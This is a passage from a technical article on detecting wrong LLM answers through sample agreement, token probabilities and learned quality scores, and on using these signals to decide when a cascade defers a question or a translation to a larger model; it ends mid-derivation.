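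The F1 figures also imply how many answers a gate would accept. Gemini 1.0 Pro answered 28 percent of the NQ-Open questions correctly. At the threshold with the best F1, a gate using the exact match rate kept 73 percent of the right answers, and 54 percent of the answers it accepted were right. It must therefore have accepted about 0.73 × 0.28 / 0.54 = 38 percent of all answers, including about a quarter of the wrong ones. On PopQA, where the model was right 15 percent of the time, a gate using semantic entropy kept 69 percent of the right answers, and 45 percent of the answers it accepted were right, so it must have accepted about 23 percent of all answers.

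When the model is weak, about half the answers accepted at the threshold that maximizes F1 are wrong. A stricter threshold of 0.6 on the best agreement measure raised accuracy among accepted PopQA answers to 69 percent, similar to the rise from 28 to 63 percent on NQ-Open.

LLM judges did clearly worse than the agreement measures in the first version, but they come closer in the later one. The judges now give a score from 0 to 100 instead of choosing among three verdicts, and they include GPT-4o. Excluding the tuned average, a judge was the best method in 8 of the 24 combinations, an agreement measure in 11 and a measure based on token probabilities in 5. GPT-4o was the best judge in 19 of the 24. GPT-3.5 was still barely better than chance at judging answers to GSM8K's arithmetic problems, whichever model had given them. In general, the better a model did on a question set, the better it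 judged other models' answers to it.

### The cost of comparing

All the agreement measures need the extra answers, but they differ in how much computation the comparison takes. With 16 answers in total, cosine similarity takes 16 passes through a small network, one for each answer. Non-contradiction takes 30, because the entailment model runs on the original answer paired with each of the 15 others, in both orders. Semantic entropy also compares the extra answers with one another, for a total of up to 16 × 15 = 240 passes.

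In the later version of their study, Bouchard and Chauhan still warn against using entailment-based measures in systems that have to respond quickly, but they no longer name BERTScore. BERTScore had been slow at least partly because of how it was programmed. In August 2025, a change to the uqlm library made it about 43 times faster by choosing the processor once at the start instead of before every comparison (CVS Health, *Release Notes*, 2026).

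For a low-stakes system with short answers, cosine similarity or the exact match rate is a reasonable first choice. The exact match rate suits numbers, multiple-choice letters and names, because a right answer can be written in only a few ways. Entailment is worth the extra computation when answers are full sentences and a contradiction would do harm.

### What became of BLEURT

Bouchard and Chauhan included BLEURT among the agreement measures in the first version of their study, but they reported its results only in charts. For Gemini 1.0 Pro, an entailment-based measure had the highest F1 of the agreement measures on all six question sets, so BLEURT can't have been the best on any of them.

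CVS Health then removed BLEURT from Bouchard and Chauhan's library in version 0.2.0, released on July 25, 2025, and programs that still call it now stop with an error. The release notes give no explicit reason, but they record that the same version added support for Python 3.13 and that BLEURT doesn't work with it. The most likely reason is therefore that BLEURT's software is outdated, so its removal is poor evidence about how well it measures agreement. The later version of the study also omits BLEURT, as does the library's list of measures from November 2026, which still includes BERTScore and cosine similarity.

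BLEURT is also probably of little use for comparing repeated answers. It was trained to rate a candidate against a reference, but neither of two answers from the same model is a reference. Its score may change when the two texts are swapped, whereas cosine similarity and BERTScore F1 are symmetric. Its training on human ratings of translations also rewards fluency, and a language model's wrong answers are as fluent as its right ones.

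### Long answers

A single similarity score for a long answer doesn't show where a mistake is. If nine of ten statements are right and the tenth varies from sample to sample, almost any whole-text similarity score will be high. Manakul and colleagues therefore scored each sentence separately, but noted that one sentence can still mix true and false information.

Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, had a language model break each answer into claims. For example, "Anna Reed, born in Leeds in 1950, won two Olympic medals" contains separate claims about her birthplace, birth year and medals. They then compared several ways of scoring a claim $s$ against $m$ sampled answers $y_1, \dots, y_m$.

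The most direct way asks an entailment model how probable it is that each sampled answer implies the claim, and takes the average:

$$c(s) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} p_e(y_j, s)$$

Bouchard and colleagues use only entailment models to compare claims with full answers, because cosine similarity and BERTScore are meant for texts of similar length. A six-word claim and a 200-word answer get very different embeddings even if the answer contains the claim word for word.

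Similarity scores become usable if the sampled answers are broken up as well. Each claim is then paired with its closest counterpart in every sample, and the score is the average similarity of these pairs. With sentences in place of claims and BERTScore as the similarity measure, this score equals 1 minus the BERTScore variant of SelfCheckGPT. A third approach turns each claim into a question, such as "Where was Anna Reed born?", asks the model that question several times, and uses any of the usual scores to measure how well the short answers agree. A fourth builds a network that links every claim to the sampled answers that imply it, and treats the most central claims as the most trustworthy.

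The simple entailment score did at least as well as the more elaborate methods across several models and question sets, including a new set of 400 questions on chemistry, physics, biology and geography. The matching step that similarity scores require therefore adds work without a clear gain in accuracy. Scoring claims generally worked better than scoring sentences.

Entailment models also have a length limit. Since January 2026, CVS Health's library has let developers use a language model for the entailment step when answers exceed that limit. This makes the method similar to SelfCheckGPT's prompting variant, which requires many model calls.

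Claim scores also let a system filter an answer instead of accepting or blocking all of it. The system drops the claims whose confidence is below a threshold and has a model rewrite the answer from the rest. Bouchard and colleagues found this highly effective at making long answers more factual. It suits answers whose claims stand on their own, such as biographies, but is riskier where one claim qualifies another, since removing the qualification can make the remaining claim misleading.

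### Combining the measures

No single measure works best everywhere, so a developer with graded answers can train a classifier on several of them. *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard, 2026) tested this with GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro on nine datasets of short answers, long answers and program code, with ten extra samples per question. For short answers, the classifier received the five agreement measures above, including BERTScore and cosine similarity, along with token probabilities and the model's own estimate of its correctness.

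The best combination had a higher AUROC than the best single measure in 30 of 32 settings. This is a demanding comparison because Chauhan and colleagues chose the best single measure using the test data, which no developer could do. Gains appeared with as few as 100 graded answers. Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, gave the best balance of accuracy and stability.

The gains were often small. On code, the combination raised AUROC from 0.87 to 0.89 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.84 to 0.85 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On long answers about the world's largest rivers, the best combination for GPT-4o reached only 0.71 at telling true claims from false ones. Code also needed different agreement measures, one of which uses a language model to judge whether two programs would give the same output for every valid input.

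A more practical benefit may be calibration, the match between a score and the real chance of being right. In a calibrated system, about 80 percent of the answers that score 0.8 are correct, which makes thresholds easy to interpret. Raw similarity scores are not calibrated. In 29 of the 32 settings, a combination had the smallest average gap between score and actual accuracy, and the best combination's gap never exceeded 0.06.

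Chauhan and colleagues tested whether a combination of measures tuned on one dataset also works on another from the same field, such as a second set of mathematics problems. The combination still beat the best single measure in 23 of 28 cases. Moving to a different field would be a harder test.

### When the model repeats its mistake

The main objection to all these methods is that a model can give the same wrong answer every time. Agreement is then high, semantic entropy is zero, and the gate accepts the answer. A better similarity score or entailment model doesn't help, because the answers do agree.

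Bouchard and Chauhan encountered this with Gemini 1.5 Flash. The table gives the average exact match rate between each model's original answer and its 15 additional answers.

| Question set | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.0 Pro | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| PopQA | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| GSM8K | 0.83 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| SVAMP | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
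| CSQA | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| AI2-ARC | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.81 |

On the two multiple-choice sets, CSQA and AI2-ARC, Gemini 1.5 Flash gave nearly the same answer every time, even at temperature 1. The agreement measures had AUROCs between 0.46 and 0.56, which is about chance. Sampling more answers didn't help, and raising the threshold didn't make the accepted answers more accurate.

On CSQA, however, the model also repeated most of its wrong answers. The best gate kept 97 percent of the right answers, and 84 percent of the answers it accepted were right. Together these figures imply that at most 87 percent (0.84/0.97) of all the answers were right, so at least 13 percent were wrong. The extra answers differed from the original only 1 percent of the time. Even if they differed only on questions the model got wrong, it still repeated its wrong answer about nine times out of ten.

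Some of this certainty is only apparent, and the model's token probabilities can reveal it. On AI2-ARC, the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens had an AUROC of 0.93 for Gemini 1.5 Flash. If a model gives its answer a probability of 0.99, all 15 extra answers match it 86 percent of the time, and at 0.9999 they nearly always do. These two cases are hard to distinguish from 15 samples but easy to distinguish from the probabilities. Token probabilities also require no extra sampling, but not every provider discloses them, and Bouchard and Chauhan couldn't get them for GPT-3.5.

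Probabilities don't help when the model gives a false answer a probability close to 1. Popular misconceptions, such as those in TruthfulQA, are likely examples. Detecting these errors takes information from outside the model, and SelfCheckGPT gives a rough idea of how much it helps. When ChatGPT compared GPT-3's sentences with the first paragraph of the real Wikipedia article instead of 20 samples, its AUC-PR for entirely false sentences rose from 53.2 to 65.3, and its correlation with the human ranking of passages rose from 78.3 to 86.1. The paragraph covers only part of what GPT-3 wrote, so a full article might have helped more. Other models can also supply outside information, as long as they haven't learned the same mistake.

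How often consistent errors occur depends on the model and the questions. The table covers four older models on multiple-choice questions that were easy for them. Chauhan and colleagues tested newer models on harder questions. They found that combining agreement measures worked nearly as well without token probabilities as with them, while combining token probabilities from a single answer helped little. The samples in their tests must have varied enough to be informative, unlike those on AI2-ARC.

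A developer can cheaply check whether a model's answers vary by asking it a few hundred typical questions five times each and computing the exact match rate, or the average similarity for longer answers. If nearly all the answers agree, repeated sampling adds expense but little information. If they vary, people still need to grade the answers on which all the samples agree, because the error rate among those is the lowest that a filter based on agreement alone can reach.

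## Deciding when a translation should go to a larger model

Repeated sampling is a poor way to decide when to use a larger model if the goal is to save money. Fifteen extra translations from a model one tenth the size of the large one take about one and a half times as much computation as a single translation from the large model. Translation cascades therefore need a signal that takes less computation. Gupta and colleagues use the probabilities that the small model assigned to its own words, and use BLEURT only to measure quality. In *Translate Smart, not Hard*, Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) use a learned quality score to decide which translations go to the larger model.

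### Three rules that read token probabilities

Gupta and colleagues built their cascades from FLAN-T5, a family of Google language models with 80 million to 11 billion parameters. In the main experiments, FLAN-T5 Base answers first and FLAN-T5 Large takes the deferred questions. The small model computes a probability for every token it writes, so the signal costs almost nothing. For a classifier that picks one label, the natural measure of confidence is the probability of that label, which researchers call Chow's rule after a 1970 paper. A translation has one probability per token, $p_1, \dots, p_n$, and there are several ways to combine them:

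$$\text{Chow-Sum} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_i \qquad \text{Chow-Average} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_i$$

$$\text{Chow-Quantile}(\alpha) = \text{the } \alpha\text{-quantile of } \log p_1, \dots, \log p_n$$

Chow-Sum is the log-probability of the whole translation. With $\alpha = 0$, Chow-Quantile is the log-probability of the least certain token, and with $\alpha = 0.5$ it is the median. In each case the gate defers the translations with the lowest scores. Four invented translations show how the rules differ:

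| Translation | Tokens | Chow-Sum | Chow-Average | Lowest token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short: three tokens at 0.5, the rest at 0.95 | 5 | −2.18 | −0.44 | 0.50 |
| Long: three tokens at 0.5, the rest at 0.95 | 30 | −3.46 | −0.12 | 0.50 |
| One token at 0.02, the rest at 0.98 | 30 | −4.50 | −0.15 | 0.02 |
| Every token at 0.85 | 30 | −4.88 | −0.16 | 0.85 |

In the first two rows, the model is unsure of the opening and nearly sure of everything after it. Chow-Sum defers the long translation before the short one because each extra token adds a negative number to the sum. Chow-Average defers the short one first because the uncertain opening makes up more of its average. Gupta and colleagues call this length bias. They found the same pattern in their French-to-English data, where the average probability of a token rose with its position, Chow-Sum tended to defer long outputs, and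 Chow-Average tended to defer short ones.

The last two rows show that a sum or an average can hide one very uncertain token. Chow-Sum and Chow-Average both rate the translation with a single token at 0.02, which may be a wrong name, as slightly safer than the one with mild doubt throughout. Scoring by the lowest token catches that error. In the real outputs, the lowest-token score flagged repetitions and unknown characters, while the 0.8-quantile tended to defer short outputs such as headlines. Neither setting was best for every language pair.

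### A rule trained on BLEURT differences

Since no single quantile works everywhere, Gupta and colleagues trained a small neural network to combine several. Its input is 22 numbers per translation: the sum, the average and 20 quantiles. For question answering, the label is 1 if the large model is right and the small one wrong, and 0 otherwise. Translations are rarely just right or wrong, so for translation the label is the large model's BLEURT score minus the small model's. If the large model's translation scores 0.80 against the reference and the small model's 0.55, the gain from deferring is 0.25. The network learns to predict this gain from the small model's probabilities by minimizing the squared error over roughly 8,000 sentences per language pair. References and the large model's translations are needed only for training.

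The table gives the percentage by which each rule's AUC-DF, the area under the deferral curve, exceeds that of random deferral.

| Rule | German to French | English to French | French to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chow-Sum | 0.0 | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| Chow-Average | 0.5 | 0.9 | −1.0 |
| Lowest token | 0.3 | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| 0.8-quantile | 2.8 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| Learned rule | 3.6 | 2.3 | 3.0 |

The learned rule had the highest AUC-DF on all three language pairs, but it beat the best simple rule for each pair by only 0.001 to 0.003. Its practical advantage is that a developer doesn't have to find out which simple rule suits the language pair. The gains were much larger on some other tasks, at 15 percent over random on TriviaQA's trivia questions and 10 percent on MNLI, where the model labels pairs of sentences.

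Gupta and colleagues also measured how well each rule identifies the German sentences that FLAN-T5 Large translates better than Base. The AUROC was 0.51 for Chow-Sum, 0.56 for Chow-Average and 0.62 for both the learned rule and the best quantile. Token probabilities are thus only slightly informative about which translations to defer. Adding internal activations from both models to the input didn't help on this measure, although it helped considerably on MNLI.

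### What the gate may be learning from BLEURT

BLEURT scores tended to fall as outputs got longer. The correlation was negative for all three language pairs and all five sizes of FLAN-T5, ranging from −0.10 to −0.58. For the Base model, length accounts for about 34 percent of the variation in BLEURT from English to French (a correlation of −0.58) and 4 percent from French to English (−0.20).

Some long translations deserve a low score, and a larger model would probably do better on them. Gupta and colleagues found repetitive text in the longest French-to-English outputs. For example, a sentence about a new David Bowie album ends with "a little bit a little".

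BLEURT may also give lower scores to long texts that are error-free. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) found this fault in other learned scores in *Penalizing Length*. They took professional translations that they treated as error-free, joined one to five consecutive segments of a document, and scored each passage. The score should have stayed level as segments were added. But when MetricX-24, a learned score from Google, worked without a reference, it fell by 4.0 to 8.0 points out of 100 between one segment and five, depending on the language. A minor error lowers the score by 4 points on that scale. With a reference, the fall was smaller. They attribute the fault to MetricX's training data, which contains few long translations without errors, and they reduced it by training the score to predict errors per unit of length. They didn't test BLEURT, so a similar bias there is plausible but unproven.

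The choice of label limits the damage such a bias could do. Suppose BLEURT gives a translation of quality $q$ and length $n$ the score $q - \lambda n$, where $\lambda$ is an unjustified penalty per token. With $S$ for the small model and $L$ for the large one, the label is

$$(q_L - \lambda n_L) - (q_S - \lambda n_S) = (q_L - q_S) + \lambda\,(n_S - n_L)$$

The length penalty cancels when the two translations are equally long. It inflates the gain only when the small model's translation is longer than the large model's. This often happens when the small model repeats itself, and the gate should defer in that case anyway. The main risk is that the gate sends a correct but wordy translation to the large model because of its length.

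The gate can learn about length, because Chow-Sum divided by Chow-Average equals the number of tokens, and both are among its 22 inputs. A rule that partly amounts to "defer long outputs" would suit FLAN-T5 Base, but it could fail with a newer small model that rarely repeats itself. Gupta and colleagues can't rule this out with their translation results, because they grade the cascade with the same score they used for the training labels. Ratings by people, or at least a different score, would be a better test. The scores for the two pairs that translate into French are also in doubt, since the BLEURT paper that Gupta and colleagues cite describes a model trained on English.

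### Quality estimation

A live system has no reference translation, so it can't use BLEURT to decide when to send a translation to a larger model. It can instead use quality estimation, which predicts a translation's quality from the source text and the translation alone. Translation companies already use quality estimation to decide which machine translations need further work. According to the survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026), the usual pipeline accepts a translation that meets a threshold and otherwise passes it to a model that corrects it.

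The gate in Farinhas and colleagues' cascade is CometKiwi, which Rei, Treviso and colleagues built for a WMT contest (*CometKiwi*, 2022). It feeds the translation and its source together into a multilingual network similar to BERT, so it can compare them word by word, as BLEURT does with a candidate and a reference. Each of the network's 24 layers produces a vector for every token. CometKiwi sums these vectors across layers using learned weights, and a small second network turns the result for a special token at the front into one score. The first stage of training used 657,000 human ratings of translations in 24 language pairs, with references as additional input. The second stage left out the references.

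The scores matched human ratings much better for some languages than for others. The rank correlation of Rei and colleagues' best combination of models was 0.87 for Romanian to English and 0.38 for English to Japanese. In *Scaling up COMETKIWI*, Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues (2023) replaced the network with one of 10.7 billion parameters and trained it on over 940,000 ratings in 38 language pairs. Its correlation averaged 0.555 over the eight language pairs in that year's contest, compared with 0.485 for the 2022 model.

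### A 7-billion and a 70-billion model

Farinhas and colleagues paired the 7-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions of Tower-v2. The small model translates a whole batch of texts, CometKiwi scores the translations, and the system sends the lowest-scoring share to the large model. The share depends on the budget, so there is no fixed threshold to choose. When texts arrive one at a time, the system can instead set a threshold from earlier scores and keep updating it, which gave similar results.

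The cascade was tested on the 11 language pairs of the 2024 WMT contest. Quality was measured with a reference-based version of MetricX, because a gate that selects by CometKiwi would have an unfair advantage if CometKiwi were also the quality measure. The large model was better on average for every language pair, but it gave the better translation for only 43 percent of individual texts. For the other 57 percent, the two models were about equal or the small model was better, so a perfect gate could produce better translations on average than the large model alone while using it less than half the time.

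The cascade with CometKiwi as the gate matched the large model's average MetricX score when it deferred 50 to 60 percent of the texts. Farinhas and colleagues also tried deferring the longest texts, the shortest texts, and the texts with the lowest average log-probability under the small model. All three rules did slightly better or slightly worse than random deferral. The log-probability rule is the same as Chow-Average, which did little better on Gupta and colleagues' translations, so it was a weak signal in both studies. Farinhas and colleagues didn't test quantiles or a learned rule, and it is still unclear whether CometKiwi would beat those by much.

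In an experiment by Zhang, Xu and colleagues, CometKiwi's scores for error-free passages fell by 1.5 to 5.6 points as the passages grew from one segment to five, so a CometKiwi gate probably sends some long texts to the larger model unnecessarily. But if deferring the longest texts works about as well as chance, the gate's success can't come from length alone. A score without this length bias might make a better gate.

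### When deferral saves computation

A scorer adds its own cost on every text to the usual cost of a cascade. With a deferral rate of $D$, the cascade is cheaper than using the large model for everything as long as

$$c_S + c_Q + D\,c_L < c_L \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad D < 1 - \frac{c_S + c_Q}{c_L}$$

where $c_S$, $c_Q$ and $c_L$ are the costs per text of the small model, the scorer and the large model. Farinhas and colleagues approximate the cost of a run as two arithmetic operations per parameter and token. Both translators write about equally many tokens, so the token counts cancel and the costs can be replaced by model sizes. With the small CometKiwi, which has 0.5 billion parameters, the break-even rate is 1 − 7.5/70, or 89 percent. With the large one, which they count as 10.5 billion, it is 1 − 17.5/70, or 75 percent.

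The same formula gives the computation a cascade uses at any deferral rate, as a share of what the large model would use on every text:

| Scorer | Break-even rate | 30% deferred | 50% deferred | 60% deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (token probabilities) | 90% | 40% | 60% | 70% |
| CometKiwi, 0.5 billion | 89% | 41% | 61% | 71% |
| CometKiwi, 10.5 billion | 75% | 55% | 75% | 85% |

The larger scorer adds 10/70, or 14 percentage points, to the cost at every deferral rate. To offset that, it would have to reach the same quality with a deferral rate at least 14 points lower. With either scorer, the system matched the large model by MetricX at a deferral rate between 50 and 60 percent. The two rates therefore differ by at most 10 points, so on that evidence the small scorer is the better choice.

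A system that defers more than the break-even share costs more than using the large model alone. AUC-DF, which Gupta and colleagues report, averages quality over all deferral rates, including those no one would use, so the part of the curve below the break-even rate is more useful to a developer. The formula also leaves out waiting time, as Farinhas and colleagues acknowledge. A deferred text goes through the small model and the scorer before the large model starts, so its user waits longer than if the text had gone straight to the large model.

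The spare computation could instead go into reranking, where the small model writes several translations and CometKiwi picks the best. Reranking $K$ translations per text takes $K(c_S + c_Q)$ computation. With the small scorer, reranking five translations takes as much computation as a cascade that defers 43 percent of the texts, and reranking nine takes nearly as much as the large model. Farinhas and colleagues found that the cascade gave better quality, again measured by MetricX, with less computation.

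### Why the paper gives two deferral rates

*Translate Smart, not Hard* reports in its abstract that the cascade matches the large model while using it for 30 to 50 percent of the texts. In the MetricX experiment, the figure was 50 to 60 percent. The lower range comes from a separate human evaluation, which covered fewer languages and used a looser definition of matching.

For that test, Farinhas and colleagues sampled 500 English texts for translation into Spanish and 500 for Japanese. One professional translator per language scored the outputs of both Tower models side by side, from 0 to 100. A cascade counted as comparable to the large model if a statistical test found no significant difference between their average scores at the 0.01 level. Cascades that deferred 30 to 50 percent of the texts met this condition and were also significantly better than the small model alone.

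Finding no significant difference is weaker evidence than reaching the same average. Suppose the difference between the cascade's score and the large model's score on each text has a standard deviation of 15 points. Over 500 texts, the standard error of the average difference is $15/\sqrt{500} = 0.67$, so at the 0.01 level only a gap of more than about 1.7 points would be significant. A cascade that scored one point worse would therefore still count as comparable. Using the 0.01 level instead of the usual 0.05 makes this more likely.

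The test with people is still valuable because MetricX and CometKiwi were both trained on human ratings collected for WMT and may share faults. It also covers English to Japanese, the pair on which Rei and colleagues' 2022 models did worst. But with only one translator per language, we can't tell how much the result depends on that person's taste. A developer who needs the large model's full average quality should plan to send it 50 to 60 percent of texts, which saves 29 to 39 percent of the computation with the small scorer. If a loss too small to detect in 500 texts is acceptable, sending 30 to 50 percent may be enough, which saves 39 to 59 percent.

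Farinhas and colleagues also worked out the best possible gate from the translators' scores, and it did much better than CometKiwi. Beyond a certain deferral rate, translation quality with this gate declined again, because the fixed budget forced it to send the larger model texts that the small model had translated better.

### Low quality or a large gain

CometKiwi estimates how good the small model's translation is, while Gupta and colleagues' learned rule predicts how much better the large model's would be. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *RouteLMT* why this gain is the right target when the number of calls to the large model is fixed. The cascade's average quality equals the small model's average quality plus the total gain on the deferred texts divided by the number of all texts. Suppose the small and large models score 40 and 45 on one sentence, and 70 and 90 on another. If only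 one sentence can be deferred, deferring the one with the lower small-model score adds 5 points, while deferring the one with the larger gain adds 20.

To see how much this matters, they used translation models with 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, between English and both Chinese and Russian. They measured quality with XCOMET, a learned score that uses references, on a scale of 100. Each signal chose 30 percent of the sentences for the large model:

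| Signal | Average gain per deferred sentence |
|---|---|
| The true gain | 19.48 |
| The true quality of the small model's translation | 16.73 |
| Gain predicted by RouteLMT | 12.13 |
| Quality predicted by the same kind of model | 11.77 |
| Length of the source, longest first | 9.35 |
| Random choice | 5.83 |

A perfect quality score would capture 86 percent of the possible gain, even though its rank correlation with the true gain is only 0.67. Predicting gain and predicting quality differ by only 0.36 points, and both are far from perfect. Predicting quality is therefore a reasonable shortcut, and more accurate predictions would help more than a better target. RouteLMT makes its prediction from the small model's internal state after that model has read the source sentence but before it translates anything. The small model therefore doesn't have to translate deferred sentences, but RouteLMT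 can't detect a mistake that appears only in the finished translation. Luo and colleagues didn't compare RouteLMT with a CometKiwi gate.

Choosing by length clearly beat choosing at random here, unlike in the Tower cascade. One likely reason is that a model with 0.6 billion parameters does poorly on long sentences, as FLAN-T5 Base did, while the 7-billion-parameter Tower model handles them. XCOMET may also have a length bias, and Luo and colleagues warn that a gate trained on an automatic score can inherit that score's biases.

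Deferral can also make a translation worse. Among the sentences that RouteLMT sent on, 8.19 percent lost at least 5 points, slightly more than with random choice (7.10 percent). In one case, the large model wrongly expanded "WA" in a headline about jails to Western Australia, while the small model had left the abbreviation alone. Luo and colleagues then added a check on the small model's finished translation to avoid deferring good ones. Severe losses fell to 5.69 percent and the average gain rose to 16.73. That gain matches the table's figure for the true quality of the small model's translation, so the check probably used reference-based scores, which a live system doesn't have. With a quality estimate that doesn't need a reference, the improvement would be smaller.

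### Wrong dates and numbers

A quality gate can only defer the errors that its score detects. Kalogeros, Ntalakas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Translation Error Detection*, tested the 2022 CometKiwi model on 1,850 English sentences, each with a correct Greek translation and a copy of that translation containing one deliberate error. CometKiwi scored the correct version higher for 94.49 percent of the sentences. They also tested five multilingual embedding models, which work like SBERT but place sentences from different languages in one space, so the cosine between source and translation serves as a score. The best of these scored the correct version higher for 89.30 percent.

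CometKiwi was much less sensitive than the embedding models to errors in dates and times. It was also less sensitive to errors in numbers, but clearly more sensitive to errors in tense, pronouns and who did what to whom.

Gating is harder than this test because the gate has to score a single translation with no correct version to compare it with. A wrong delivery date may lower the score a little but leave it above the threshold, so a CometKiwi gate is likely to accept a fluent translation that contains one. In contracts or medical instructions, errors like this may be the most harmful. Separately checking that the numbers and dates in the source reappear in the translation would take very little compute, and a multilingual embedding model could add a second signal at a much lower cost than a call to the large model.

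## Agreement among small models as the signal to defer

CometKiwi works as a gate because it was trained on hundreds of thousands of translations that people had rated. Most tasks have no such ratings. Soiffer and colleagues propose a signal that needs no training. They measure how much the answers of several small models agree, and call a large model only if the answers differ too much.

*Agreement-Based Cascading for Efficient Inference* (Kolawole et al., 2025) had already applied the idea to tasks with a fixed set of possible answers, where two models either agree or don't. With models rented through an API, its cascade cut the average price per request by a factor of 2 to 25 compared with earlier cascades. Free text needs a graded measure of agreement, such as a similarity score.

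### One score, two decisions

Suppose three small models answer a question. A similarity score gives 0.82 for answers 1 and 2, 0.40 for answers 1 and 3, and 0.45 for answers 2 and 3. Each answer's agreement score is its average similarity to the other two:

$$A(y_1) = \frac{0.82 + 0.40}{2} = 0.61 \qquad A(y_2) = \frac{0.82 + 0.45}{2} = 0.635 \qquad A(y_3) = \frac{0.40 + 0.45}{2} = 0.425$$

The system uses the agreement scores both to choose an answer and to decide whether to keep it. It compares the highest score, 0.635, with its threshold. If the threshold is 0.6, it returns the second answer. If the threshold is 0.7, it discards all three answers and sends the question to the large model.

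With three models, the highest agreement score is the average of the two largest similarities, because any two of the three pairs have an answer in common, so the 0.40 doesn't affect the decision. If two models agree perfectly and the third writes something unrelated, the highest score is 0.5. Soiffer and colleagues also tried deferring on the average of all the agreement scores, which is 0.557 here, and got nearly identical results. With only two models, both answers have the same score, so the system can decide whether to defer but needs another rule to choose between them.

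### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

Translation researchers know this way of choosing an output as minimum Bayes risk decoding. In the usual form, which Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) describe in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, one model writes $n$ candidate translations of a sentence, and each candidate serves as a makeshift reference for the others. The system returns

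$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y_i} \; \frac{1}{n-1} \sum_{j \neq i} u(y_i, y_j)$$

where $u$ is a similarity score. The risk of a candidate is its expected loss, $1 - u$, measured against the translations the model considers likely. Averaging over the other candidates estimates that expectation, so the candidate closest to the rest has the lowest estimated risk.

In the cascade, each candidate comes from a different model, so a weak model's answer counts as much as a strong one's. The cascade also uses the winning average as a measure of confidence, which ordinary minimum Bayes risk decoding doesn't do.

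A known weakness of the method is that choosing outputs by a score raises that score even if the outputs don't improve. Kovacs and colleagues had Gemini 1.0 Pro write 128 candidate translations per sentence in 14 language pairs and selected among them with one score at a time. Compared with the model's most probable translation, selecting by BLEURT raised the average BLEURT score from 77.3 to 82.3 and lowered BLEU from 26.4 to 21.0. Each reference-based score they tried was highest for the outputs selected with it.

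People then marked the errors in translations of 400 source segments from each of six language pairs. Translations chosen by a single score were no better than the most probable translation, possibly because selection favored fluent but inaccurate candidates. People did not check translations chosen by BLEURT alone. Choosing by average rank across many scores gave significantly better translations. A cascade could use that rule to pick its answer, but it would still need a separate score to decide whether to defer.

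### Four tasks against a 70-billion-parameter model

Soiffer and colleagues used small models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters from five open families (FLAN-T5, mT0, Gemma, Llama and Qwen), and Llama 3.1 70B as the large model. Every model always chose the most probable next token, so the answers differed because of the models, not because of the random sampling that makes a single model's repeated answers differ.

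The four tasks in the main results are answering questions from a given passage (SQuAD), answering trivia questions without a passage (TriviaQA), summarizing news articles (CNN/DailyMail), and translating French to English. The table gives the quality of the best agreement cascade and the best cascade with a token-probability gate when each uses 40 percent of the large model's computation.

| Task | Grader | Agreement cascade | Token-probability cascade | 70B model alone |
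|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | accuracy | 0.843 | 0.823 | 0.827 |
| CNN/DailyMail | ROUGE-L | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.267 |
| French to English | BLEURT | 0.747 | 0.744 | 0.747 |
| TriviaQA | accuracy | 0.750 | 0.776 | 0.807 |

On SQuAD, the cascade scored 84.3 percent, compared with 82.7 percent for the large model alone. The cascade can outperform the large model because the small models correctly answer some questions that the large one gets wrong, and the cascade keeps some of those answers. On TriviaQA, the token-probability gate did clearly better.

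The SQuAD result is less impressive when compared with the best alternative. The reported accuracies fit a sample of 1,500 questions, so the lead of 1.6 points over the large model is 24 questions. If exactly one of the two systems was right on 150 of those questions, the standard error of the gap would be $\sqrt{150}/1500$, or 0.8 points, and the lead would be about two standard errors. The winning setup was also the best of 60 combinations of ensemble and similarity score compared on the same questions, so its true lead is probably smaller.

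The token-probability cascade in the table starts from Qwen2.5 7B because that model had the highest area under the deferral curve (AUC-DF), 0.8217. A cascade that starts from mT0-Large, which has 1.2 billion parameters, had an AUC-DF of 0.8211 and higher accuracy at the 40 percent budget (0.831). The agreement cascade's advantage over a low-compute token-probability gate on SQuAD is therefore about 1.2 points rather than 2.

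The agreement cascade reached 98 percent of the large model's SQuAD accuracy in an average of 163 milliseconds, compared with 410 for the large model. Several ensembles that include Qwen2.5 7B have this same average under different scores, so it is almost certainly that model's own running time, with no deferral. Choosing the answer closest to the others was accurate enough by itself, raising accuracy from 0.783 for the ensemble's best member to at least 0.811. The time saved here therefore comes from combining answers rather than from deciding well when to defer. The mT0-Large cascade was faster, at 109 to 119 milliseconds, and a lighter agreement ensemble of mT0-Large, Qwen2.5 1.5B and FLAN-T5-Large took 87.

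### Why a weaker model can help

A model that is usually worse than another can still help identify when the other is likely to be wrong. Soiffer and colleagues tested this on three translation directions with two Qwen2.5 models, of 1.5 and 0.5 billion parameters. The system always returned the larger model's translation and used the smaller one only to measure agreement. On German to French, the smaller model's average BLEURT score was 0.40 and the larger one's 0.58. Deferring to a 7-billion-parameter model based on agreement gave an AUC-DF of 0.6307, compared with 0.6263 for the best token-probability rule and 0.6130 for random deferral. The gain over random deferral was about a third larger with agreement than with the token-probability rule.

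A simple model explains why. Suppose the weak model is right with probability $q$, whether or not the strong model is right, and that when both are wrong they give the same wrong answer with probability $m$. Agreement then occurs on a share $q$ of the strong model's right answers and a share $(1-q)m$ of its wrong ones. The AUROC of agreement as a signal of the strong model's correctness is

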